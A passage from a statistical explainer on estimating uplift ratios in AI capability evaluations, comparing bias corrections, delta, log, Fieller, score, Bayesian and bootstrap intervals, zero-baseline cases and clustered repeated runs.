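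Žnidarič, in *Asymptotic expansion for inverse moments of binomial and Poisson distributions*, derives series for the averages of 1/K and 1/K², from which the next term of the variance follows. For a rare baseline the relative variance is

1/m + 6/m² + 34/m³ + …

The correction to the mean formula starts at 2/m², which is small compared with 1. The correction to the variance formula starts at 6/m², which is larger relative to 1/m, so the formula underestimates the variance by a fraction of roughly 6/m. At m = 20 that fraction is 30%, before counting later terms. The relative error in the standard deviation is about half as large, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

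At 10 expected successes, the true standard deviation is 60% greater than the formula's value. It is about 10% greater at 35, 7% greater at 50 and 3% greater at 100. A tolerance of 10% is a matter of judgement, but it is reasonable here because an error of that size changes the width of an interval only slightly.

Noise in the numerator adds to these errors, because dividing by a noisy baseline magnifies it. The first-order formula adds CVx² to the relative variance, but the correct addition for a rare baseline is about CVx²(1 + 3/m), which is 15% more at m = 20.

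In both earlier examples, the formula gives too small a standard deviation, which makes the ratio look more certain than it is. For true rates of 0.45 and 0.15 with 20 attempts per side, the formula gives 1.76, but the exact value is 2.58. The formula for the mean is almost exactly right there, so checking only the mean would have missed the error. For true rates of 0.6 and 0.4 with 50 attempts per side, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.312, and the exact value is 0.346.

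### Why common baselines need fewer successes

The figure of 35 applies to baselines that rarely succeed. Twenty expected successes could come from 50 attempts at a 40% success rate or from 2,000 attempts at 1%. The standard deviation of the count is about 3.5 in the first case and 4.4 in the second. The count varies less when success is common because it can't exceed the number of attempts.

Žnidarič's series include this effect. Writing q for the baseline's failure rate, 1 − p0, they give a mean factor of

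1 + q/m + q(1 + q)/m² + …

and a relative variance from the baseline of

q/m + (2q + 4q²)/m² + …

The correction to the variance is (2 + 4q)/m times the first term. This factor falls from 6/m for a baseline that very rarely succeeds to 4.4/m for one that succeeds 40% of the time. The next table shows roughly how many expected successes are needed for the true standard deviation to be within 10% of the formula's, again counting only the baseline's noise.

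| True baseline rate | Expected successes needed | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35 | 3,500 |
| 5% | 33 | 670 |
| 20% | 30 | 150 |
| 40% | 25 | 63 |
| 60% | 21 | 35 |

The required number of baseline successes varies much less with the baseline rate than the required number of attempts does, so a rule of thumb based on m is more useful than one based on sample size. For example, 100 attempts would be more than enough for a baseline that succeeds 40% of the time but far too few for one that succeeds 1% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute compared 6 completed network attacks in 10 attempts with 3 in 10. A baseline rate of 30% implies only 3 expected successes in 10 attempts, which is far below any of these levels.

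The evaluator doesn't know m, because it depends on the true baseline rate, and the observed count is only a rough guide to it. If a rare baseline has 20 expected successes, the observed count will fall between 12 and 29 in about 95% of repeats, so a count of 29 doesn't establish that m was large enough. An estimate of p0 from earlier work helps, and so does checking whether the conclusion would still hold if m were somewhat lower than the observed count.

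No fixed number of attempts can guarantee a given relative error for every baseline, because any sample size fails if the success rates are low enough (Mendo, 2025, *Estimation of relative risk, odds ratio and their logarithms with guaranteed accuracy*). The alternative is *inverse binomial sampling*, which means continuing until the group has produced a chosen number of successes, r, and recording how many attempts, N, that took.

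Running the baseline until it reaches a fixed number of successes, r, removes the denominator problem. If this takes N attempts and the baseline's true success rate is p0, the average of N/r is exactly 1/p0, and its relative variance is exactly (1 − p0)/r. The evaluator multiplies by N/r instead of dividing by a noisy rate, so there is no chance of a zero, no bias and no higher-order terms. The drawback is that N is unpredictable. A baseline that succeeds 15% of the time needs 133 attempts on average to reach 20 successes, and one that succeeds 1% of the time needs 2,000. That may be acceptable for automated runs of an old model, but it is harder to arrange with human participants.

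### Mean scores and the coefficient of variation

Some evaluations grade each answer on a scale and compare mean scores, so there are no successes to count. If the baseline's mean score is roughly normal and comfortably above zero, the corresponding expansions are

mean factor ≈ 1 + CVy² + 3CVy⁴

relative variance from the baseline ≈ CVy² + 8CVy⁴.

These are also asymptotic series, for a distribution that excludes denominators near zero. The coefficient of CVy⁴ is 8, of which the second-order term contributes 2 and the cubic term contributes 6.

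The international guide to measurement uncertainty already has a general formula for this correction. Bich (2025) explains in *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008* that the formula's next terms for the variance include squared second derivatives and products of first and third derivatives. Applied to X/Y, the formula gives 8CVy⁴ + 3CVx²CVy². The first term confirms the coefficient of 8, and the second adds the magnified noise from the numerator.

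The guide's main text had no such correction for the mean. The amendment mentioned earlier as a draft adds one and is now in force. ISO's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2026) lists it as approved on 27 July 2026.

Bich and Pennecchi (2025), in *Amending an inconsistency in JCGM 100:2008*, illustrate the correction with a sum of two squares, and their second-order results agree with simulation in every case. The derivatives of a sum of squares are zero beyond the second order, so the second-order expansion is exact. The ratio x/y has nonzero derivatives of every order in y, so a second-order approximation always omits some terms, and its accuracy depends on how large they are.

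The true standard deviation is about 4% greater than the first-order value when CVy is 0.1, and about 11% greater when CVy is 0.15. A reasonable rule is therefore to use the variance formula for mean scores only when CVy is at most about 0.15. The same limit works tolerably well for success rates, where it requires at least roughly 44(1 − p0) expected successes. For a rare baseline, this is about 44, which is somewhat stricter than the 35 needed.

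Ratsimalahelo cites an older, stricter rule from the statistician William Cochran that the bias is small relative to the standard error if CVy is below 0.1. For success rates, this requires more than 100(1 − p0) expected successes, or more than 60 for a baseline that succeeds 40% of the time. The rule is useful for an evaluator who wants to ignore the bias, but one who calculates it with the second-order mean formula can accept a larger CVy.

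### Correct moments do not make the ratio normal

A common next step is to assume that the estimated ratio is normally distributed with the calculated mean and variance. This assumption can be badly wrong even if the mean and variance are exactly right, because a normal distribution is symmetric and the distribution of a ratio usually has a long upper tail.

With true rates of 0.6 and 0.4 again and 50 attempts per side, the exact mean of the ratio is 1.549 and its standard deviation is 0.346. A normal distribution with these values would put 2.5% of the estimates above 2.23 and 2.5% below 0.87. Summing the binomial probabilities gives 4.1% above and 0.3% below. The total is close to the expected 5%, but nearly all of it is on the high side, where estimates overstate uplift.

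The skewness of the ratio in this example is about 1, even though the baseline has 20 expected successes. It was about 1.6 with 20 attempts per side and true rates of 0.45 and 0.15. When baseline successes are rare and the numerator is precise, the skewness falls slowly, as about 5/√m, where m is the expected number of baseline successes. That is five times the skewness of the baseline count. With 100 expected successes, the variance formula is almost perfect, but the ratio still has a skewness of just over 0.5.

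The long tail also means that the average is not a typical result. Bich notes that in an asymmetric distribution the mean can be far from the most probable value, with the median somewhere between them. For a ratio of success rates, the median is usually close to the true ratio R, so an estimate is about as likely to be too low as too high, even though the average estimate is too high. This is because the observed ratio exceeds R whenever X − RY is positive, and this difference averages zero and is roughly symmetric.

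Marsaglia finds that many ratios are close to normal, but the conditions for this exclude most uplift ratios. For independent groups, the rule requires a CVy below 0.25 and a CVx above about 0.44. The second condition requires a noisy numerator. Noise in the numerator enters the ratio linearly, so the ratio is close to normal if the numerator is normal and contributes most of the noise. In an uplift evaluation, the numerator is usually more precise than the denominator. In the example with 50 attempts per side, CVx is only 0.12.

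*The distribution of the ratio of two independent normals* gives a different condition. It cites a theorem that justifies a normal approximation over a limited range around the true ratio if the denominator's coefficient of variation (CVy) is below 0.1 and some further requirements are met. Galeone and Pollastri, by contrast, argue that the normal approximation to an estimated ratio of means generally fails and that one should use the ratio's actual distribution.

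One can calculate the chance that a ratio X/Y falls below some value t without approximating the ratio as normal. If Y is practically always positive, X/Y is below t exactly when X − tY is below zero. Marsaglia uses this to get the distribution of the ratio from that of the difference, which is exactly normal if X and Y are. In the example with 50 attempts per side, treating the two observed rates as normal gives a 4.3% chance of a ratio above 2.23 and a 0.3% chance of one below 0.87. Both are close to the exact values, although the calculation uses no moments of the ratio.

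## Which confidence intervals for a ratio hold up in small samples?

For two independent success rates, the best general choice is the *score interval*, which P. A. R. Koopman derived from a chi-square test. The delta method can also give a usable interval when applied to the logarithm of the ratio. The *plain delta interval*, which is the estimated ratio plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can be very inaccurate unless the baseline has many successes.

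The table shows 95% intervals from four methods, including one named after E. C. Fieller. The first column of results uses the example of 9 successes in 20 against 3 in 20, where the estimated ratio is 3. The second uses 30 in 50 against 20 in 50, where the estimate is 1.5.

| Method | 9/20 against 3/20 | 30/50 against 20/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain delta | −0.45 to 6.45 | 0.89 to 2.11 |
| Log | 0.95 to 9.48 | 0.997 to 2.26 |
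| Fieller | 1.13 upwards, no upper limit | 1.02 to 2.37 |
| Score | 1.05 to 9.31 | 1.01 to 2.29 |

In both examples the log interval includes 1, the value for no uplift, and the score interval doesn't. The first example is close to the 5% significance level, so whether the result is significant depends on the method. The log method gives a p-value of 0.06, the chi-square test 0.04 and Fisher's exact test 0.08. An evaluator who chose the method after seeing the data could get either answer, so it is best to choose it beforehand.

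### The plain interval and the log interval

Both delta-method intervals start from the first-order variance formula. In the example, the squared coefficients of variation are 0.061 and 0.283. Their sum is 0.344, and the square root of that sum, 0.587, is the standard error as a fraction of the ratio.

For the plain interval, this again gives a standard error of 1.76. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 3.45, so the interval is 3 ± 3.45. Its lower end is −0.45, but a ratio of success rates can't be negative.

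The plain interval also depends on which group's rate is the numerator. The baseline's rate divided by the model's is 1/3, and the plain interval for that ratio is −0.05 to 0.72. This excludes 1, although the plain interval for the original ratio includes it. The same data and method therefore give different answers about whether the model is better.

Correcting the bias doesn't help. Ratsimalahelo proposes a delta interval centred on the bias-corrected ratio, with second-order terms in the variance. In the example, the centre moves from 3 to 2.15 and the standard error rises from 1.76 to 2.17, so the interval becomes −2.10 to 6.40. The interval is still symmetric, unlike the distribution of the ratio.

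The log interval starts from log R = log X − log Y. The slope of log x is 1/x, so the first-order standard error of log X is the coefficient of variation of X. The standard error of log R is therefore the same 0.587 as before. The 95% interval for log R is ln 3 ± 1.96 × 0.587, or −0.052 to 2.249, and exponentiating the ends gives 0.95 to 9.48 for R. This is the same as multiplying and dividing the estimate of 3 by 3.16, whereas the plain interval adds and subtracts 3.45.

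Although both are first-order approximations, the logarithm is closer to a straight line than the ratio is. If D is again the relative error in the baseline count, the ratio varies as 1 − D + D² − D³ + …, whereas its logarithm varies as

−log(1 + D) = −D + D²/2 − D³/3 + …

The delta-method intervals for the ratio and for its logarithm both keep only the linear term, −D, where D is the relative error in the baseline's success rate. The next two terms, which both intervals drop, are half and a third as large on the log scale as on the ratio scale. For example, if the ratio is 3 and the baseline scores 2 instead of 3, the ratio rises by 1.5, but if the baseline scores 4, the ratio falls by only half as much, 0.75. The logarithm of the ratio changes more evenly, rising by 0.41 or falling by 0.29.

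The log interval also stays consistent when the ratio is inverted, because inversion only changes the sign of the logarithm. The interval for the baseline's rate divided by the model's is 0.11 to 1.05, the reciprocals of the original endpoints, 9.48 and 0.95.

### Fieller's interval and why it can be infinite

Fieller's method avoids approximating the ratio at all. If the true ratio is r, then X − rY has a true mean of zero. For each candidate r, we can test whether the observed value of X − rY is significantly different from zero, and the interval consists of all the values of r that pass. With independent groups and z = 1.96, r passes if

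(X − rY)² ≤ z²[Var(X) + r²Var(Y)].

Collecting the powers of r gives

[Y² − z²Var(Y)]r² − 2XYr + [X² − z²Var(X)] ≤ 0.

The coefficient of r² equals Y²(1 − g), where g = z²CVy². If g is below 1, the left side is a parabola that opens upwards, and the values that pass lie between its two roots:

R[1 ± z√(CVx² + CVy² − gCVx²)]/(1 − g).

If g is above 1, the parabola opens downwards, so either the values that pass lie outside the roots, or there are no roots and every value passes. In the example, g is 3.84 × 0.283 = 1.09 and the roots are −69 and 1.13. Every ratio above 1.13 passes. Ratios below −69 also pass, but we can ignore them because a ratio of success rates can't be negative.

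As Ratsimalahelo points out, the condition g < 1 means that the denominator is significantly different from zero. For success rates, this requires more than 3.84(1 − p0) observed baseline successes, with p0 estimated from the data, so four successes are always enough.

When g is very small, Fieller's formula reduces to R[1 ± z√(CVx² + CVy²)], which is the plain delta interval. With 300 successes in 500 against 200 in 500, g is 0.012, and Fieller's interval is 1.32 to 1.71 while the plain one is 1.31 to 1.69. With 30 in 50 against 20 in 50, g is 0.12, and Fieller's upper limit is 2.37 while the plain one is 2.11. Comparing the two intervals is a quick way to check whether the plain one is usable. The stricter rule mentioned earlier, a CVy below 0.1, keeps g below 0.04.

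In 1987, Leon Gleser and Jiunn Hwang proved that when a ratio's denominator may be arbitrarily close to zero, no method that always gives a finite interval can guarantee any positive level of coverage. An interval with no upper limit is therefore sometimes the only valid answer, even though it looks like a failure of the method.

An example with success rates shows why. Suppose a method gives an upper limit of 200 whenever the baseline fails all 20 attempts. If the true rates are 45% and 0.01%, the true ratio is 4,500, but the baseline fails all 20 attempts in 99.8% of repeats, so the interval almost always misses the true ratio. Raising the limit to 20,000 would not fix this, because the same problem would occur at a lower baseline rate.

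This argument requires an infinite upper limit after zero baseline successes, but an infinite limit is too cautious after three. Fieller's method treats the baseline rate as normally distributed with a mean of 0.15 and a standard error of 0.08, which puts zero only 1.88 standard errors away. But a baseline that has succeeded three times can't have a true success rate of zero, and is very unlikely to have a tiny one. Ratsimalahelo similarly objects that the method doesn't use the knowledge that the denominator is nonzero, so it can give intervals that are too long. The infinite limit may be right for a noisy mean score whose true value could be close to zero.

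### The score interval

The score interval differs from Fieller's only in how its test calculates the variances. Fieller's test takes them from the observed rates, whereas the score test recalculates them for each candidate ratio r, using the pair of true rates that best fits the data under the condition p1 = r × p0.

With x1 and x0 successes and N = n1 + n0 attempts in total, let A = r(n1 + x0) + x1 + n0. The best-fitting rates are

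p1 = [A − √(A² − 4rN(x1 + x0))]/(2N) and p0 = p1/r.

The test statistic is

(X − rY)²/[p1(1 − p1)/n1 + r²p0(1 − p0)/n0],

and r belongs to the 95% interval if the statistic is at most 3.84. Take r = 9 in the example. Then A = 9 × 23 + 29 = 236, the square root is 196, and the fitted rates are 40/80 = 0.5 and 0.056. The statistic is (0.45 − 1.35)²/0.225 = 3.6, so a true ratio of 9 is compatible with the data. Here are some other candidates:

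| Candidate ratio | Expected successes, model | Expected successes, baseline | Statistic | In the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.29 | no |
| 2 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 0.50 | yes |
| 3 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0 | yes |
| 9 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 3.60 | yes |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 4.39 | no |

A computer finds the exact limits, 1.05 and 9.31, by trying ratios until the statistic equals 3.84. The upper limit is finite because a ratio of 10 would mean a baseline rate of about 5%, and a baseline with that rate rarely succeeds three times in 20. At that rate the baseline's standard error is 0.05, well below the 0.08 that Fieller's test uses.

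*Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2011) gives an equivalent formula, but with what must be a misprint inside the braces, where the first group's number of successes appears instead of its sample size. For a candidate ratio of 1, the correct statistic is the ordinary chi-square value, 4.29. The printed formula gives 3.11, which would wrongly put 1 inside the interval.

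Evaluators don't need to program the formula themselves, because DescTools' *Confidence Intervals for the Ratio of Binomial Proportions* documents an R function that computes the score interval, the log interval and several others. The log interval comes first in the function's list of methods, so a user who wants the score interval should request it by name.

### How often the intervals contain the true ratio

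We can calculate coverage exactly for any pair of true rates by adding up the probabilities of the pairs of success counts whose interval contains the true ratio. The table shows coverage for true rates of 0.45 and 0.15 with 20 attempts per side. It leaves out the 3.9% of repeats in which the baseline never succeeds.

| Method | Coverage | Interval entirely below 3 | Interval entirely above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
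| Plain delta | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0% |
| Log | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Fieller | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Score | 96.5% | 3.5% | 0.1% |

Fieller's interval has almost perfect coverage, but it has no upper limit in 63% of these repeats. The score method also works when the baseline never succeeds, and its coverage over all repeats is 95.0%.

When the plain interval misses the true ratio, it always falls below it, understating the uplift. This is because an unusually successful baseline lowers the estimated ratio and also narrows the interval. If the true ratio is 3 and we observe 9 successes against the baseline's 6, the estimate is 1.5 and the plain interval is 0.26 to 2.74, which misses 3. With 9 against 1, the estimate is 9, which is much further from 3, but the interval runs from −8.7 to 26.7 and so contains it.

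With larger samples, overall coverage can hide this problem. For true rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and 50 attempts per side, the plain interval covers the true ratio 94.6% of the time, close to the intended 95%. But it lies entirely below the true ratio in 5.3% of repeats and entirely above it in fewer than 0.1%, when each figure should be about 2.5%. The log interval covers the true ratio 95.6% of the time, and is too low in 2.8% of repeats and too high in 1.7%. A developer who wants to show that uplift is below some threshold relies on the upper limit, and the plain interval's upper limit is too low about twice as often as it should be.

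The score interval has a milder form of the same fault. *Basic contrasts (single stratum)*, part of the documentation for the ratesci software, warns that Miettinen and Nurminen's closely related score interval can have poor one-sided coverage for a ratio even in large samples, because it tends to sit too close to 1. The documentation describes a correction for skewness as essential, and the correction seems worth using whenever a decision depends on one end of the interval.

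### What wider comparisons found

Fagerland and colleagues calculated exact coverage for many combinations of sample sizes and true rates. In the cases they illustrate, the true ratio is 2 and the groups have 10 or 40 members each. The log interval was usually too wide, with coverage above 95%. The score interval's coverage was almost always closer to 95% than that of the other approximate intervals, and it worked quite well even with 10 per group. They recommend the score interval for both small and large samples, and they advise against the log interval with fewer than 75 per group.

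However, they also found that the score interval's coverage can fall well below 95% when the groups differ in size and the success rates are low. Capability evaluations can easily meet both conditions, for example when a developer runs a new model hundreds of times and compares it with a handful of human participants who rarely succeed.

Their worked example comes from a trial of adrenaline doses for children in cardiac arrest, in which 7 of 34 patients survived for 24 hours on the standard dose and 1 of 34 on a high dose. The ratio is 7, and the denominator rests on a single survivor. The intervals were:

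| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.91 | 54 |
| Log, after adding 0.5 to each count | 0.92 | 27 |
| Score | 1.21 | 43 |
| Agresti–Min exact | 1.15 | 89 |
| Chan–Zhang exact | 1.22 | 181 |

The two exact methods guarantee coverage of at least 95% for every pair of true rates, but their intervals are wider. The Agresti–Min version is usually less conservative. With groups of 15 and 5 and a true ratio of 3, its average coverage was 96.2%, compared with 99.4% for Chan–Zhang. Fagerland and colleagues recommend Agresti–Min when coverage must not fall below the stated level.

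*Confidence Intervals for a Ratio of Two Independent Binomial Proportions* (Price and Bonett, 2008) seems to contradict Fagerland and colleagues. It also compared exact coverage, and by their account it found that the log interval's coverage was far below 95%, even in moderately large samples. The results probably differ because the two teams handled zero counts differently. The log interval can't be computed when a count is zero, so Fagerland and colleagues replaced it with the range from zero to infinity, which always contains the true ratio. When they left those cases out instead, their coverage figures agreed with the earlier ones.

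The log interval's coverage can depend heavily on how we count repeats in which the baseline never succeeds. Suppose the true rates are 50% and 1%, with 40 attempts per side. The baseline, at 1%, fails every attempt in 67% of repeats. If we count those repeats as covering the true ratio, the log interval's coverage is 94%. If we leave them out, it is 82%. Both figures are correct, but the second is more relevant to an evaluator who has a finite log interval and wants to know how far to trust it.

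Climate scientists face the same problem when they estimate how much human emissions have raised the probability of an extreme weather event. They run a climate model with and without the emissions, then divide the event's frequency in the first set of runs by its frequency in the second. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (Paciorek, Stone and Wehner, 2018) tested ten methods on 100 scenarios, each with 5,000 simulated datasets. The scenarios had 25 to 400 runs in each set, true ratios from 1 to 16, and event probabilities from 1% to 20% in the runs with emissions.

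Paciorek and colleagues judged the lower and upper limits separately, each of which should be on the correct side of the true ratio 95% of the time. With 100 runs per side, coverage for the score method was mostly above 95% at the lower limit and somewhat below 95% at the upper limit, which matches the pattern in the 20-attempt example. The delta method's upper limit was much less consistent, with coverage far below 95% in some scenarios. The delta method also often gave no interval when events were rare. In the most extreme scenario with 100 runs, the probability of an event without emissions was 0.06%, so about 94% of simulated datasets would contain no events in the runs without emissions.

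### Tests on language-model evaluations

The best-known warning about small samples in AI evaluation comes from Bowyer and colleagues, who tested intervals for a single success rate, for the difference and the odds ratio between two models, and for the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy. They also tested clustered questions, but they didn't test the ratio of two success rates.

The single-rate simulation used 100 randomly drawn true rates, with 200 simulated tests per rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The 92.5% coverage mentioned earlier, for nominal 95% intervals at 100 questions, is therefore an average over all 100 rates. With 100 questions, the textbook interval's exact coverage is 94.3% at a true rate of 50%, but only 87% at a true rate of 2%. Baselines in dangerous-capability evaluations often have low success rates, so the average overstates coverage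 for them.

When Bowyer and colleagues compared two independent models, the textbook interval for the difference had coverage far below its target in small samples. For the odds ratio, intervals based on Fisher's exact test were too wide. The researchers state that the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook interval, doesn't extend to ratios or odds ratios. In their summary table, they rate the delta method's coverage in small samples as poor.

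That verdict is too broad for ratios. The delta method extends the central limit theorem's normal approximation to smooth functions such as logarithms, and Bowyer and colleagues use it for the F1 score. For the odds ratio, Fagerland and colleagues found that a delta-method interval on the log scale was, if anything, slightly too wide. Bowyer and colleagues' experiments are good evidence against the textbook interval for a single rate, but they don't show that the log interval for an uplift ratio is too narrow.

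### When the baseline never succeeds

Suppose the model succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts and the baseline in none, which is a common outcome when the baseline is weak. The observed ratio is infinite, and neither delta-method interval exists. Fieller's method gives an empty interval because the baseline's observed rate and its estimated variance are both zero. The ratio r therefore drops out of the test, which rejects every possible value of r.

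A popular remedy is to add a small number to each count before dividing. Adding 0.5 gives 6.5/0.5 = 13. But adding 0.1 gives 6.1/0.1 = 61, and nothing in the data favours one over the other. The corresponding log intervals, with the same amount added to each sample size, show how little either number means:

| Added to each count | Estimated ratio | 95% log interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 0.78 to 216 |
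| 0.1 | 61 | 0.12 to 31,000 |

Both intervals include 1, although a chi-square test of equal rates gives a p-value of 0.008. The adjustment produces an upper limit that the data don't support and obscures fairly good evidence that the model is better than the baseline. Adding 0.5 is also unsafe when the counts are positive. Fagerland and colleagues found that the adjusted log interval sometimes had coverage markedly below 95% for true rates at which other methods did well.

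The score interval needs no adjustment. Its lower limit is 1.76. It has no upper limit because the fitted baseline rate approaches zero as the candidate ratio grows, and a rate near zero is consistent with zero successes in 20. The evaluator can report that the model's success rate is probably at least 1.8 times the baseline's, and that the data don't put an upper limit on the ratio. If the developer's threshold is 5, the result is inconclusive. Reporting the two rates, 30% and 0%, beside the interval gives the reader some sense of their size, which the ratio doesn't show.

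### Bayesian intervals depend on the prior

A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior distribution, which describes what we believe about a rate before seeing the data. The usual choice for a success rate is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), because updating it only requires adding the number of successes to a and the number of failures to b. Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every rate is equally likely. Starting from this prior, the model's rate follows Beta(10, 12) after 9 successes in 20, and the baseline's follows Beta(4, 18) after 3 in 20.

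To get an interval for the ratio, a computer draws many pairs of rates from the two distributions, divides one rate in each pair by the other, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results. Computed exactly, the interval here is 1.03 to 8.8, close to the score interval of 1.05 to 9.31. Price and Bonett found more generally that their approximate Bayesian interval, which requires no trial-and-error calculation, performed very much like the score method.

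The agreement breaks down when the baseline has no successes, because the prior then determines the upper limit. For 6 in 20 against 0 in 20, two standard priors give:

| Prior for each rate | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 1.6 to 264 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 2.2 to about 12,400 |

Both priors are meant to express ignorance, but the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates very close to zero, and dividing by those rates produces enormous ratios. The data can't correct this, because 20 failures are about equally likely whether the true baseline rate is one in a thousand or one in a million. The lower limits under the two priors are much closer together, so they are the part worth reporting.

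Researchers disagree about which prior to use. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the uniform prior, and their Bayesian intervals had excellent coverage in their main simulations. But those simulations drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution, and a Bayesian interval always has the right average coverage when its prior matches the distribution of the true rates. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally covered at least as well as the textbook ones, which is reassuring but a lower standard than having the right coverage.

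*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compared intervals for a related problem, estimating recall, which is the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. Estimating recall from samples involves a ratio of two rates. The normal approximation often had poor coverage, while an adapted version of Koopman's interval was generally accurate. A Bayesian method with both prior parameters set to 0.5 worked best. With a uniform prior, the intervals missed slightly more often on one side than on the other.

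An evaluator can also build a prior from earlier data. If an old model succeeded in 15 of 100 comparable attempts, using those counts as the prior for the baseline success rate makes the interval's upper limit far less arbitrary. The interval then depends on whether the old attempts were comparable, so a report should also give the interval without them.

### Why the bootstrap doesn't help

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. A computer draws 20 results at random from the 20 observed baseline results, allowing repeats, and does the same with the model's results. It then calculates the ratio of the two success rates and repeats the process thousands of times. The percentile bootstrap interval spans the middle 95% of those ratios. The method is attractive because it needs no formula for the variance and doesn't assume a normal distribution.

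The bootstrap works poorly for a ratio with few baseline successes. If the baseline never succeeded, every resample also contains no successes, so the baseline rate doesn't vary across resamples. With 3 successes in 20, a resample contains none with probability 0.85²⁰, or 3.9%. The upper limit of the 95% interval is then infinite, because more than 2.5% of the resampled ratios are infinite. With 1 success in 20, 36% of resamples contain none.

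Paciorek and colleagues see no clear justification for discarding the infinite ratios, and doing so may change the coverage, although the resulting interval in the 9-against-3 example, about 1.1 to 11, looks reasonable. They tested five versions of the bootstrap and concluded that all had serious drawbacks. One version uses the standard deviation of the resampled log ratios, but in almost all of their scenarios at least one resample had a zero count, so they couldn't calculate it.

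Taking more resamples doesn't solve the problem. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 for each dataset, and their bootstrap intervals still contained the true value too rarely in small samples. Extra resamples only reduce the random error from resampling, and they add no information to a baseline with three successes.

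## What changes when runs, questions or control groups are shared?

The intervals compared so far assume that every attempt is independent of the others and that the model's results are independent of the baseline's. Many evaluations violate at least one of these assumptions. Repeated runs of the same tasks give a less certain ratio than the same number of independent attempts would. Giving the model and the baseline the same questions usually makes the ratio more certain. If several models share a control group, their ratios tend to be wrong in the same direction.

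### Repeated runs of the same tasks

Suppose an evaluator has 20 tasks and runs a model 10 times on each. These 200 runs carry less information than single runs of 200 different tasks, because a model that solves a task once will probably solve it again. The *within-task correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. With an overall success rate of 40% and a ρ of 0.5, a run has a 70% chance of success if another run of the same task succeeded.

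With n tasks and b runs of each, the variance of the observed success rate is

p(1 − p)[ρ/n + (1 − ρ)/(nb)].

The first term comes from luck in which tasks the evaluator happened to pick, and the second from luck in the runs. In the example they are 0.025 and 0.0025, so the choice of tasks contributes ten times as much variance as the runs do. Dividing the whole expression by the binomial variance, p(1 − p)/(nb), gives the *design effect*:

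1 + (b − 1)ρ.

Here the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 runs are worth about 200/5.5 = 36 independent ones. The idea comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the average number of runs per task is a reasonable substitute for b when some tasks have more runs than others.

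More runs of the same 20 tasks help very little:

| Runs per task | Total runs | Design effect | Effective number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.5 | 27 |
| 10 | 200 | 5.5 | 36 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 50.5 | 40 |

No matter how many times the evaluator repeats a task, the repeats give no more precision than 1/ρ independent runs, which is 2 here. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculated this limit for language models that classify the same item repeatedly. Across 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, the limit ranged from 1.04 to 3.13.

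A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for AI agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. The within-task correlation was between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents. They show that, for a fixed total number of runs, an evaluator should use as many tasks as possible. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. Yet for confidence intervals they recommend a standard error that divides by the total number of runs, as if all were independent. With 20 tasks, 10 runs each and ρ = 0.5, the interval would be too narrow by a factor of √5.5 ≈ 2.3.

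We can adjust a ratio's bias, standard error and interval by putting the effective number of runs into the earlier formulas. Suppose the model succeeds in 120 of 200 runs on 20 tasks, the baseline succeeds in 80 of 200 runs on 20 different tasks, and ρ is 0.5 for both. The ratio is 1.5. Treating all the runs as independent gives a relative bias of 0.75%, a standard error of 0.16 and a log interval of 1.22 to 1.84. With 36.4 effective runs per side, the relative bias is 4.1%, the standard error is 0.37 and the interval is 0.93 to 2.42, which includes 1.

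The number of baseline successes also needs adjusting, from the 80 observed to 14.5, which is well below the 25 that the variance formula requires at a baseline rate of 40%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that putting an effective number of runs into a binomial formula is only a first-order shortcut, which gets the variance right but not the rest of the distribution. Consider a baseline that succeeds 5% of the time, again with 10 runs on each of 20 tasks and ρ = 0.5. If the runs were independent, the chance of no successes would be 0.0035%. With 36.4 effective runs, the binomial formula gives 15%. If the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, the true chance is 5%.

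### Standard errors from task averages

An evaluator doesn't have to estimate ρ. Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question and computing the standard error from those averages. For questions that come in related groups, he recommends *clustered standard errors*, which treat each group as one unit. To compute one, the evaluator adds up the differences between the scores and the overall mean within each group, squares each group's sum, adds the squares, takes the square root, and divides by the total number of questions.

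The adjustment can be large. DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, Miller computed a clustered standard error of 1.34 points and an ordinary one of 0.44. The design effect is the square of their ratio, about 9, so the test is about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

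Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. An evaluator with 20 tasks should at least replace 1.96 with 2.09, the value for a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom.

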